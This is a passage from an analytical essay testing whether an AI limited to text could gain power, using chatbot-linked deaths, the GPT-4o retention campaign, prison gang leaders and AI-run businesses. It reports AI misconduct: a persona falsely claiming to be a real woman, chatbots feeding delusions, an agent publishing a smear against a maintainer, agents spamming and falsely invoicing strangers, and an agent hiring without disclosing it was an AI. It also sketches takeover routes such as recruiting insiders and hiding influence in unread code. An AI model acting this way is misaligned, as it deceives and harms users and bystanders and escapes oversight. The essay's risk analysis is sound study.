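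The whole exchange was only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. His wife argued with him, tried to distract him and hid his phone. His daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. But nobody had the authority to keep him at home, and his family didn't learn that the friend in New York was a chatbot until they opened his messages the next day.

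Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's policies reflected its emphasis on keeping people engaged. Four months after the death, the same persona invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a rooftop bar in Manhattan. It therefore made such invitations to users in general, and had not singled out Wongbandue or worked out what would persuade him in particular.

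### Cases that rest partly on allegations

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut, according to police. He had posted several hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos the chatbot told him that he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose.

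His mother's estate claims in a lawsuit that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody else and turned him against her over months of conversation. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. OpenAI did not address the merits of the claims. The estate also describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT, and Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* lists earlier criminal charges against him, including one for violating a protective order.

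A lawsuit against Google describes a case closer to the AI-box games. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, came to believe that the company's chatbot Gemini was conscious, was his wife and was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. His father alleges that Gemini sent him there in September 2025 to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident". Gavalas went, armed with knives, but no truck appeared. He killed himself a few days later. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports Google's reply that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

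These missions were meant to "liberate" the chatbot, according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The family also says Gavalas never asked for the persona that gave him his instructions.

If the complaint is accurate, conversation with a chatbot was enough to send a man out armed to free it. That would be an extreme example of the influence premise of the any-channel argument, but poor evidence for the choice premise, which requires outputs that benefit the system. Gemini does not run in a warehouse in Miami, so Gavalas could have followed every instruction without giving it any new access. The instructions fit a science-fiction story far better than the real world, and a system could not gain wider access this way unless its instructions matched the real world.

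More lawsuits followed in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a plan to help her murder him. These allegations do not establish what either person would have done without the chatbot.

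### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, the default for the previous 15 months. Users protested within hours. The company reversed its decision within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and soon restored GPT-4o as an option.

The protesters had mixed reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the campaign's hashtag in its first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, and these posts were more likely to demand rights for users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they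 may not represent the many more people who lost the model and wrote nothing.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o running, but in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which may have been several hundred thousand people.

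The protest was longer and louder this time. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement but left GPT-4o available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

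The August campaign probably succeeded because OpenAI could restore the model cheaply and the complaints came from paying customers. By February most users had moved to newer models, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the same complaints. What the company stood to lose seems to have mattered more than the number of posts.

Nothing indicates that GPT-4o aimed at any of this. Its users were used to its warm and agreeable manner, and they complained because they missed it. Some people who followed the campaign thought they recognised the model's style in the appeals, and users may well have asked it for help with writing them. That help would not show that the model was trying to keep itself available, because it would help with any other letter too.

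Still, conversation alone had created enough loyalty to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months, and Tarsney counts staying in operation as a form of power. GPT-4o gained no new permissions in that time, and its makers took some conversations away from it. Keeping some of its access for a while is much less than the growing power implied by the any-channel argument.

The episode also suggests that AI systems could become harder to switch off without any of them trying to. If companies keep the models that people are devoted to and drop the rest, models that inspire devotion will become more common. But companies also select against such models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much of a company's income comes from devoted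 users.

### How common harmful reliance is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the first group contained about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. Some people will have been in more than one group.

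These figures include everyone who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause. About 1 in 300 people worldwide have schizophrenia, so 800 million users drawn at random would include about 2.7 million people with that illness alone. Many of them would show no signs of it in a given week's messages. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is therefore consistent with ChatGPT causing no psychosis or with it causing or worsening a great deal.

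A January 2026 study by Anthropic, *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at the chatbot's part. It used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's own model, Claude, for ones that could distort what users believed, what they valued or how they acted. The classifier found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and actions in about 1 in 6,000. At the last rate, 100 million conversations a day would include nearly 17,000 with severe potential to distort users' actions.

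A conversation with the potential to distort someone's actions may not lead them to act. Anthropic's rates are also per conversation and OpenAI's are per person, so they cannot be compared directly. But users tended to rate conversations with more of this potential higher, so a company relying on customer satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse.

### What the chatbots caused

Wongbandue's cognitive decline, Soelberg's instability and Chail's psychosis offer partial explanations for what they did. Gavalas was going through a divorce, according to his family's lawyer. People with delusions have long found messages in ordinary things, and Chail thought he heard voices in the static from his car radio. Unlike static, which could only prompt a delusion, a chatbot can build on one because it replies, remembers names and adds detail.

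To measure how much difference this makes, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without chatbots, and nobody has such a comparison for these cases. It would also have to include people whom a chatbot talked out of acting. They rarely appear in court or in the news, and Chail did so only because he had reached the castle.

Journalists and lawyers also tend to select the most dramatic cases. One lawyer, Jay Edelson, represents the Adams estate, the Gavalas family and the parents of a 16-year-old who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure too. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* describes a separate suit by Soelberg's own estate over the same events, so one murder-suicide led to at least two suits.

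Selection can also hide cases. A person who quietly gives away savings or leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may never connect the loss with the conversation, and families often have no access to the transcripts. The known cases could therefore make violence caused by chatbots seem more common than it is, and smaller harms seem less common.

The evidence that a chatbot caused someone to act is strongest for Wongbandue, because the chatbot encouraged the meeting, assured him that it was a real woman and gave him the address. For Chail, the evidence suggests that the chatbot contributed to his confidence, perhaps to his timing, and also to his decision to stop. The evidence is weakest in cases where the only public account is a legal complaint written to win damages.

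### Reach and aim

A system has *reach* if it changes what many people do, and *aim* if it changes what chosen people do, towards a chosen end. Mass chatbots clearly have reach, but these cases don't show that they have aim. The men set out for a castle, a railway station and a warehouse, or turned on a relative, and each acted on his own longings or fears. None controlled money, machines or permissions that would have been much use to an AI. Scattered influence of this kind can do a great deal of harm without giving the system any power.

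The GPT-4o campaign was different because thousands of people pushed for the same thing. Nobody had to coordinate them, because OpenAI had taken the model away from nearly everyone at once and they all knew which company to complain to. A company that withdraws or restricts a popular system should therefore expect attached users to object all at once, whether or not the system has goals of its own.

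A deliberate system would have to find people who could help it. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand can grant valuable access, for example as a network administrator. If these people were as likely as anyone else to show signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI's 560,000 would include 560 of them. The real number is probably lower, because acute illness makes it hard to keep a responsible job and colleagues tend to notice it. The emotionally attached group would include about 1,200 people with such access. They may be the greater concern, because someone can be devoted to a chatbot and still do a job well. Blake Lemoine was working as an engineer at Google when he put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer.

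Having found such a person, the system would need to make requests that corresponded to real accounts and machines. It would have to keep to one purpose across many conversations, unlike Chail's companion, and avoid requests strange enough to alarm a spouse or a colleague. It might also need the help of several people who did not know about one another. Nothing in the recorded cases shows a chatbot doing this. (AI agents that contact people or institutions on their own initiative raise a separate question, since they have tools as well as conversation.)

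The cases also cannot show that an AI trying to gain power through conversation would fail. As far as anyone can tell, these chatbots were not trying to, so the fact that they gained nothing is weak evidence about a system that was trying. Most of the people were also unwell or isolated, so their compliance is a poor guide to how a healthy administrator would respond to a careful request. The controlled experiments on persuasion come closer to testing that, though with much lower stakes.

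Having an aim would also make a system easier to catch in one respect, because a company can search its logs, and the same unusual request in hundreds of conversations would stand out more than hundreds of unrelated delusions. But someone has to search the logs and act effectively on what they find. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered alerting the police. O'Brien reports that she got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people the following February.

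## Prisoners who directed organisations from their cells

Unlike mass chatbots, which reach hundreds of millions of people but have shown no lasting aim, a jailed gang boss or rebel leader knows what he wants. But guards limit and monitor his contacts, and he cannot physically reach anyone outside. Some prisoners have still got thousands of people to act, so they are a natural comparison for an AI that can only send text. Their cases bear mainly on the resources and conversion premises of the any-channel argument, because each leader depended on what other people owned or could do.

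### The PCC in São Paulo

In 1992, police killed 111 prisoners after a riot at São Paulo's Carandiru prison. The following year, a group of survivors, by then in a harsher prison, founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Command of the Capital), or PCC. By 2018 the gang had about 29,000 sworn members and branches in every Brazilian state.

In May 2006 the PCC, a prison gang, attacked police, transport and banks in São Paulo while inmates rioted in more than 90 prisons. Dozens of police officers died. The city came to a standstill for four days, and the attacks ended only after officials met the gang's jailed leader, Marcola, in person. Lessing argues in *A Hole at the Center of the State* that prison gangs gain political leverage both by organising violence and by holding it back.

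In *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), the political scientists Lessing and Denyer Willis studied the PCC's day-to-day control using more than 500 files that police had seized in 2012 from a PCC bookkeeper and a disciplinarian. Over five months, the gang's branch for the interior of São Paulo state supplied about 500 dealers on credit with drugs worth about $3.2 million. They estimate that between 14 and 27% of this debt went unpaid. The branch could break even on crack, its main product, with losses of up to 23.5%. Its largest running cost apart from the drugs was transport for families visiting jailed members, at about $45,000 a month.

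The files record 203 punishments, of which only one, an execution, was violent. Nearly all the others were suspensions or expulsions. Lessing and Denyer Willis think these mild penalties worked because the PCC kept careful records and had a reputation for fairness, so other criminals took a suspension as a sign that a dealer was unreliable. Fear probably helped too, since the gang had won control of the prisons by killing its rivals, and any dealer might end up in prison. The files cover only one region for about a year, and the disciplinarian may have left out some violence.

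The top leaders, most of them in the same prison, had final authority over everything but seem to have used it sparingly. In January 2012 they ordered members to pay their drug debts by 20 February or face automatic suspension. The order could be short, about a hundred words in English, because regional officers already knew who owed what and how to suspend members. The files list more than 1,100 deliveries to individual dealers but contain few messages from the leaders, although the police may have missed others.

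### The Mexican Mafia's tax

The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in southern California, has perhaps 150 to 300 full members. Yet it takes 10 to 30% of the revenues of hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger than itself, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011).

Tabarrok was describing work by David Skarbek, who explained in 2011 why the street gangs pay. Most drug dealers expect to go to jail sooner or later, and the Mexican Mafia can hurt them there. As an invented example, suppose a dealer takes in 50,000 dollars a year and the Mexican Mafia demands 20%, or 10,000 dollars. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of going to jail that year, he should pay as long as the punishment there would be worse than losing 20,000 dollars. If the chance were 1%, the punishment would have to be worse than losing a million. The threat would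 hardly work on the purchasing clerk, who has little reason to expect jail.

Skarbek says the dealers also get services in return for the tax: the gang enforces deals, protects property and settles disputes among people who cannot go to court. Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive punishment*, calls a gang that does this a "stationary bandit", the economist Mancur Olson's term for a ruler who protects the people he taxes because he profits when they prosper. If the gang's protection raised the dealer's takings above 62,500 dollars, he would be better off even after the 20% tax.

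Skarbek relied on federal indictments and other legal documents, which may make the gang look more orderly than it was because prosecutors had to prove a conspiracy. But the explanation also fits Brazil. Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that mass imprisonment strengthens the PCC because it makes criminals on the street more likely to end up under the gang's power.

### Öcalan's call

Abdullah Öcalan founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began fighting the Turkish state in 1984 in a conflict that has killed more than 40,000 people. Turkey has held him on the prison island of İmralı since 1999. On 27 February 2025, politicians from the pro-Kurdish DEM Party who had visited him read out his call for the PKK to lay down its arms and dissolve. The PKK announced in May that it would do so, and in July a group of fighters put their weapons into a pit at a ceremony in northern Iraq.

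In August 2026, Turkey's parliament voted 468 to 88 for a law on PKK disarmament (Xinhua, *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026). The law lets lower-ranking members return from Iraq if they took no part in killings or other serious crimes, but it excludes Öcalan and the senior commanders. Its measures apply only after the security agencies find that the PKK has surrendered all its weapons and the National Security Council confirms this (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026).

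The two sides then argued about who should move next. In October the PKK's leadership announced that its last fighters had left Turkey, but The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) notes that the announcement included no independently verified count of weapons. In November, Turkish security sources told the state news agency that the group had left 14 more positions in northern Iraq, as soL Haber's *PKK'nin Irak'ta 14 alanı daha boşalttığı bildirildi* (2026) reported. On 4 December Turkey began practical steps towards disarming the group, according to Euronews' *تركيا تبدأ خطوات تنفيذية لنزع سلاح حزب "العمال الكردستاني* (2026).

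Twenty-one months after Öcalan's message from prison, the PKK had declared itself dissolved and withdrawn from Turkey, but had not verifiably given up its weapons. Its commanders did not simply obey him. One of them, Cemil Bayık, objected that the law did not clearly connect surrendering weapons with a move into democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*. Another, Murat Karayılan, said of Öcalan, "He can run the process. We cannot" (translated from the Turkish in Rastinews' *Karayılan’dan Öcalan vurgusu*, 2026). He may have meant it, but the claim is also useful in bargaining, because it gives Turkey a reason to free Öcalan.

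The Turkish government wanted this message to get out. It would hardly have let visitors carry a call for a new offensive, so the episode shows what Öcalan could do with his jailers' help. But that help also strengthened his position. The August law was the first to come out of direct negotiations with him, according to Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026). Later that month, Bianet's *Takip ve Değerlendirme Kurulu 4 alt komisyon kurdu* (2026) reported that he was almost certain to get a role in an official subcommittee on disarmament, though nobody had announced one. A company might similarly widen an AI's access because it needs something the AI can do.

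### What the messages relied on

All these leaders were addressing organisations that already existed. The PCC's order about debts needed lists of debtors, officers to act on them and members who cared about staying in. Öcalan's call needed commanders who could bring fighters home from the mountains. The AI behind the purchasing clerk's terminal has nothing like this. A new version of a popular chatbot is better placed, because it inherits users who trusted the old one, but those users have no ranks, meetings or common plan. (An AI with money could try hiring strangers online, who need no loyalty.)

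Lieutenants worked out the details of the jailed leaders' orders. Marcola had replaced the PCC's pyramid of command with rotating posts, which makes the gang less dependent on any one officer. The PKK's commanders negotiated over which positions to leave and when. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a jailed leader keeps formal authority, but his lieutenants have much of the real authority because he can check so little of what they do. He therefore controls less than the number of people who act on his message would suggest. Copies of an AI might be more dependable lieutenants if they all had the same stable aim, but they would need their own accounts and machines, which a narrow channel does not provide.

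The gangs could also reward and punish. An AI that only the clerk can read has no way to punish her. It could not even carry out a threat to reveal her secrets, because it can't communicate with anyone else. It can gain influence over her by doing useful work, but she can usually get similar help from another system, whereas a dealer in a Los Angeles jail cannot escape a gang's punishment by turning to another gang.

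Skarbek's mechanism suggests one way around this. The dealer pays today because he expects to be in a cell in a few years. Someone who expected AI systems to control her job or mortgage one day might likewise do a favour for one now. But she would have to believe that this particular system would gain that control, remember her and keep its side of the bargain. The Mexican Mafia's threats are much easier to believe because it already runs the cells where the dealer expects to end up.

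Followers must also be able to tell that an order is genuine. Well-known politicians relayed Öcalan's, and he repeated it in a video that July. A chatbot's user can see which service she is using, but anyone can make up a message and attribute it to a chatbot, and the company can change the model without changing its name. Even a genuine message may reveal little about the system's aims, because the user's own prompts helped shape it. A network administrator who received instructions "from the AI" through a stranger would have good reason to ignore them.

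An AI has advantages that no prisoner has. Through a mass chat service it can hold millions of conversations at once, while Marcola could hold only one, so it can look for the rare person who is both willing and able to help. It can be useful to a stranger within a minute, whereas the PCC's founders had to earn the trust of men who had reason to be suspicious. It also does not grow old, though its makers can retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. These advantages would make recruiting easier, but many recruits would still have to act on the same plan without any of them reporting it.

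### Leaders who lost control

More than 11 million people are in prison worldwide, and very few of them direct anything outside. Most never tried, so we can't infer from this how often attempts fail, but historians and journalists tend to write about the prisoners whose orders mattered.

Some leaders lost their organisations to lieutenants they relied on, even though they could still communicate. The PCC's founders gave orders and expected obedience. One founder later testified that in their time "we had the last word" (Lessing and Denyer Willis's translation). Marcola took over from them in an internal coup in 2002.

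Abimael Guzmán, who founded Peru's Shining Path guerrillas, is the closest counterpart to Öcalan. In 1993, a year after his capture, he called from prison for peace talks. Many of his followers accepted the change, but a faction fought on under another leader, and some supporters abroad dismissed his letters as a hoax. Even with an organisation and a great reputation, he could not convince everyone that the words were his own and freely written.

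Öcalan had made a similar call in 2013. The PKK began to withdraw from Turkey, but it stopped within months and was fighting the state again by 2015. He sent much the same message from the same island in 2025, so the different result must owe a good deal to what the two sides wanted at the time. For more than three years before October 2024, Turkey allowed him no known contact with his family or lawyers. He can have directed very little during that time, yet his authority survived.

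Strict isolation therefore seems to stop a leader from giving orders without necessarily ending his followers' loyalty. Weaker measures can backfire. Officials moved PCC leaders to other prisons to neutralise them, but the transfers helped the gang to dominate São Paulo's prison system and set up branches across Brazil. Lessing describes how jailed gang leaders in the United States have organised drug trafficking even from maximum-security lockdown. For an AI, the equivalent of a prison transfer would be moving a suspect system to another department, where it would interact with new users.

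### Keeping power and creating it

The PCC is the best evidence that prisoners can create power, because its founders began with no organisation. California's gangs also started from nothing. Skarbek explains in Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs* that the state had prisons for more than 100 years before it had prison gangs.

But the PCC's founders had a very wide channel for building their gang, because they were inside a crowded prison. They lived among the people they recruited and shared their anger about the Carandiru massacre. The gang gave the poorest inmates food and medicine, and it killed rivals. The authorities kept sending it new prisoners, who could not leave. An AI in a box has none of these advantages.

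The narrow channel became important later, from about 2000, as the PCC extended its rule from the prisons to the poor outskirts of São Paulo. There it banned unauthorised killings and set up its own courts. Researchers credit it with a significant part of the roughly 75% fall in the state's homicide rate. The leaders did more than preserve their power, because they turned control over prisoners into control over streets they could not visit. This is good evidence for the conversion premise, but only for someone who already controls something that people outside want or fear.

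No prisoner in these cases built an organisation starting from a few monitored messages to strangers. This is only weak evidence that it cannot happen, because no prisoner has been as far ahead of everyone around him as the AI in the quality version of the argument would be. The GPT-4o campaign came closer to being a following created through conversation alone, but its members had no leader and only wanted the model back.

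A system that starts with only the clerk would have to win its first powerful ally through the channel, which Öcalan and Marcola never had to do. If a company already cannot manage without the system's work, the system's position is more like theirs, and the company's managers may widen its channel for their own reasons, as the Turkish government did for Öcalan.

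## Turning money, code and hired labour into more resources

Marcola and Öcalan needed followers who already feared or admired them, but an AI system with some money can pay strangers. If their work earns more than it costs, the system can hire more people, rent more computers and repeat the process. This is the most practical form of the any-channel argument's conversion premise. Since 2025, several companies have tested parts of it by giving AI systems real money and telling them to make more.

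An AI system converts resources through a chain of steps. It might write a program, sell it, use the money to hire a worker and have the worker open a shop. Each step multiplies what the system has by some factor, which is below one if the step loses money. Each step also carries some chance that a bank, a customer or an official ends the attempt. The final amount is the starting amount times all the factors, and the chance of reaching it is the product of the chances of getting through each step.

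### Twenty doublings

To grow 1,000 dollars into a billion, a system has to double its money about 20 times. If someone stops 5% of attempts at each doubling, about 36% (0.95²⁰) reach a billion. If someone stops 20% each time, about 1% do.

As with the speed premise, the average can look good even when most attempts fail. At the 20% rate, nearly 99 in 100 attempts have ended with nothing after 20 doublings, but the average across all attempts is about $12 million.

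Delays lower an AI's chance of success by giving others more time to discover it. If the risk of discovery is 1% a month, an AI that doubles its money every month has an 82% chance of reaching a billion undiscovered. One that doubles its money every six months needs ten years and has a 30% chance, and one that doubles it every two years has less than a 1% chance. A bank that holds payments for a few weeks therefore adds some protection, even if it never refuses a payment.

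A system could also run many attempts in parallel. At the 20% rate, a hundred independent attempts have about a 69% chance of at least one success. But if one discovery shuts down every attempt, running more of them makes success less likely. Even at the 5% rate, the chance that all hundred attempts get past the first doubling is only about 1 in 170.

Real alarms are usually less complete. At the 5% rate, about five of a hundred attempts fail at the first doubling. If banks and companies then become more careful and stop 20% of the remaining attempts at each later step, the chance that at least one finishes is still about 75%. If they stop 40%, that chance falls to about 0.6%. Sharing a warning therefore helps a great deal only if the people who receive it become much better at stopping the next attempt.

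The example treats every doubling as equally hard, which is unrealistic. A skilled programmer can turn 1,000 dollars into 2,000 with a week or two of freelance work. Turning 500 million into a billion takes an investment fund or a large company, and auditors, tax inspectors and rivals study what it does. But a rich organisation can afford good lawyers and survive mistakes that would ruin a small one.

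### What AI-run businesses have earned

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without the model's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. The model ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

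Newer models did better with better tools and a rule that they check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. By December 2025 the business had machines in three cities and few loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). But the model could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. It also still made serious errors. It was ready to agree to an onion futures contract, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee pointed this out. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

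In 2026 Andon Labs gave more money and freedom to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. One agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. It chose the goods, commissioned a mural and hired staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop almost empty in September and the $100,000 down to $60,000.

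Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove to cook them on.

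Both businesses had set-up costs that they might recover over time. The shortest tests had fewer, and their agents lost money too:

| Test in 2026 | Length | Starting money | Money left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm café | About 4 weeks | $21,000 | Under $5,000 | Under 24% |
| San Francisco shop | About 5 months | $100,000 | $60,000 | 60% |
| One agent with a phone app | 24 hours | $350 | $250.50 | 72% |
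| Seven agents told to make money | 72 hours | $2,100 | $1,740 | 83% |
| Fifteen new businesses | 77 hours | $15,000 | $12,258 | 82% |

The last row comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lists a loss for all 15 businesses. Three of the strongest available models each invented and ran five businesses, with 1,000 dollars, a bank account and a debit card for each business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The models made 12 sales worth 826 dollars in total. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without making a sale because it spent the least.

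Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and same-day programmes for funerals. All its customers came through advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At a 4% rate, Claude's revenue would have risen from about 700 dollars to 1,640, eliminating nearly all of its 1,013-dollar loss if the extra orders had cost little to fulfil. Eleven sales are a tiny sample, but an ordinary improvement in selling might bring such a business close to breaking even.

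The seven agents in the fourth row had fewer rules and did worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they sent 2,797 emails in three days but attracted only 11 real visitors and no customers. Several were idle most of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row. Spamming and pressuring strangers earned them nothing, so this test does not support the idea that an AI with fewer scruples could easily get rich.

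The figures for the three shortest tests leave out the cost of running the models. (At the San Francisco shop, revenue fell far short of that cost, according to the SFGate reporter.) Running Bottleneck Labs' seven agents cost about 2,800 dollars, or 400 each, more than the 300 dollars each agent started with. An agent that had to pay for its own computing would have run out of money in a little over two days. In Karnofsky's version of the argument, AIs earn money to rent hardware for more copies, so every copy would have to earn at least its own running costs.

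The same kind of work looks easy in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. The best model finished with an average of about $15,500, which is nearly five doublings. Part of the difference is that the simulated business has a ready market, while most of the real ones started with no customers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the office vending machine now runs so well that he doubts people could do much better (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That machine also has customers who walk past every day, but it can't keep doubling its money because an office buys a limited number of snacks.

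### Truth Terminal

A chatbot that ran no business received more money than any of these shops earned. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot, Truth Terminal, and gave it an account on the social network X in 2024. Its crude jokes about an invented religion attracted a following, and it posted requests for funding. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

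That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after one of the jokes, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Within weeks, the coins' total market value was hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ayrey did much of the work. He had trained the model on texts he chose, he reviewed its posts before they appeared, and he controlled the wallet that held the money. Another person made the coin, and traders set its price. Truth Terminal's wallet held only a small share of the coin, so most of the market value belonged to other holders. Selling a large holding would also have pushed the price down.

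Still, the case shows that an AI's money doesn't have to grow by steady doublings. A gift of 50,000 dollars from one rich admirer to a system with 1,000 dollars would equal between five and six doublings at once. The case also shows that attention can turn into money without much business skill. But people create thousands of such coins, nearly all of which soon become worthless, and thousands of chatbots have accounts that nobody rich has noticed. Truth Terminal was probably one lucky case among many, so a system that can run many attempts has a better chance of succeeding this way than any single attempt does.

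### Hired labour and code

An AI with money can act in the physical world by hiring people, who don't need to be loyal to it or have any opinion about it. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone for as little as five minutes and offered some of them work. It did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Online platforms now let AI agents hire people for single tasks. On RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, people advertise themselves to AI agents that need an errand done or an object photographed.

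In the shops, however, people did much more than physical work. Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says it would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs had told it to look up its own attendance policy. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

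The staff also use their own judgement. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor, though he still calls Luna a decent manager. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, some of the real authority has moved from the AI to the clerk, because he understands the shop floor better. Luna watches the floor through cameras, but has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

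Hired labour is also expensive for a system that earns little. At 20 dollars an hour, 1,000 dollars buys 50 hours of work. After that, the work has to bring in enough to cover the wages, or someone has to supply more money. Employees leave when the wages stop, unlike members of a prison gang, who keep working out of fear and for reputation.

An AI can produce code with very little effort, and people often run it without reading it. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working phone app and issued 908 commands to its computer in 24 hours. That is about one every 95 seconds, too fast for a supervisor to have studied them all. The agent made several sound changes to the app, but the app went only from 61 users to 66 that day and brought in no new revenue. The agent could write software easily but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach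 customers. Few people will pay much for a program when anybody can get one from an AI.

An AI can also gain influence through code without selling it. A company that installs a program gives it access to files and accounts, and if nobody there has read the code, its author has made choices the company doesn't know about. If a purchasing clerk asks her AI for a spreadsheet that ranks suppliers, the ranking may still determine who gets her orders years after she stops asking the AI for advice. Automated tests can cover far more code than a person can read, but they usually check whether a program does what its users want, and seldom whether it does anything else.

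This route fits the any-channel argument better than commerce does, because the system needs no customers or bank account. Evidence of it is also hard to find, because an unread program that secretly favours someone looks much like one with an ordinary mistake.

### Agents that affected outsiders

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article that accused him of prejudice and attacked his character. Shambaugh did not change his mind. The agent later posted an apology, and its anonymous owner said they had left it running with little supervision.

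After Shambaugh closed one channel, the agent put pressure on him through another. This is a small example of the behaviour expected under the any-channel argument. The pressure failed, partly because he publicised the attack himself. An anxious maintainer might have given in, and an employer who found the article in a search might have believed it.

Bottleneck Labs' agents bothered many more people. One agent invoiced 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Another wrote so often to people who posted in an online job-seekers' thread that one recipient started a public discussion to ask whether others were getting the same messages. After people complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled every invoice.

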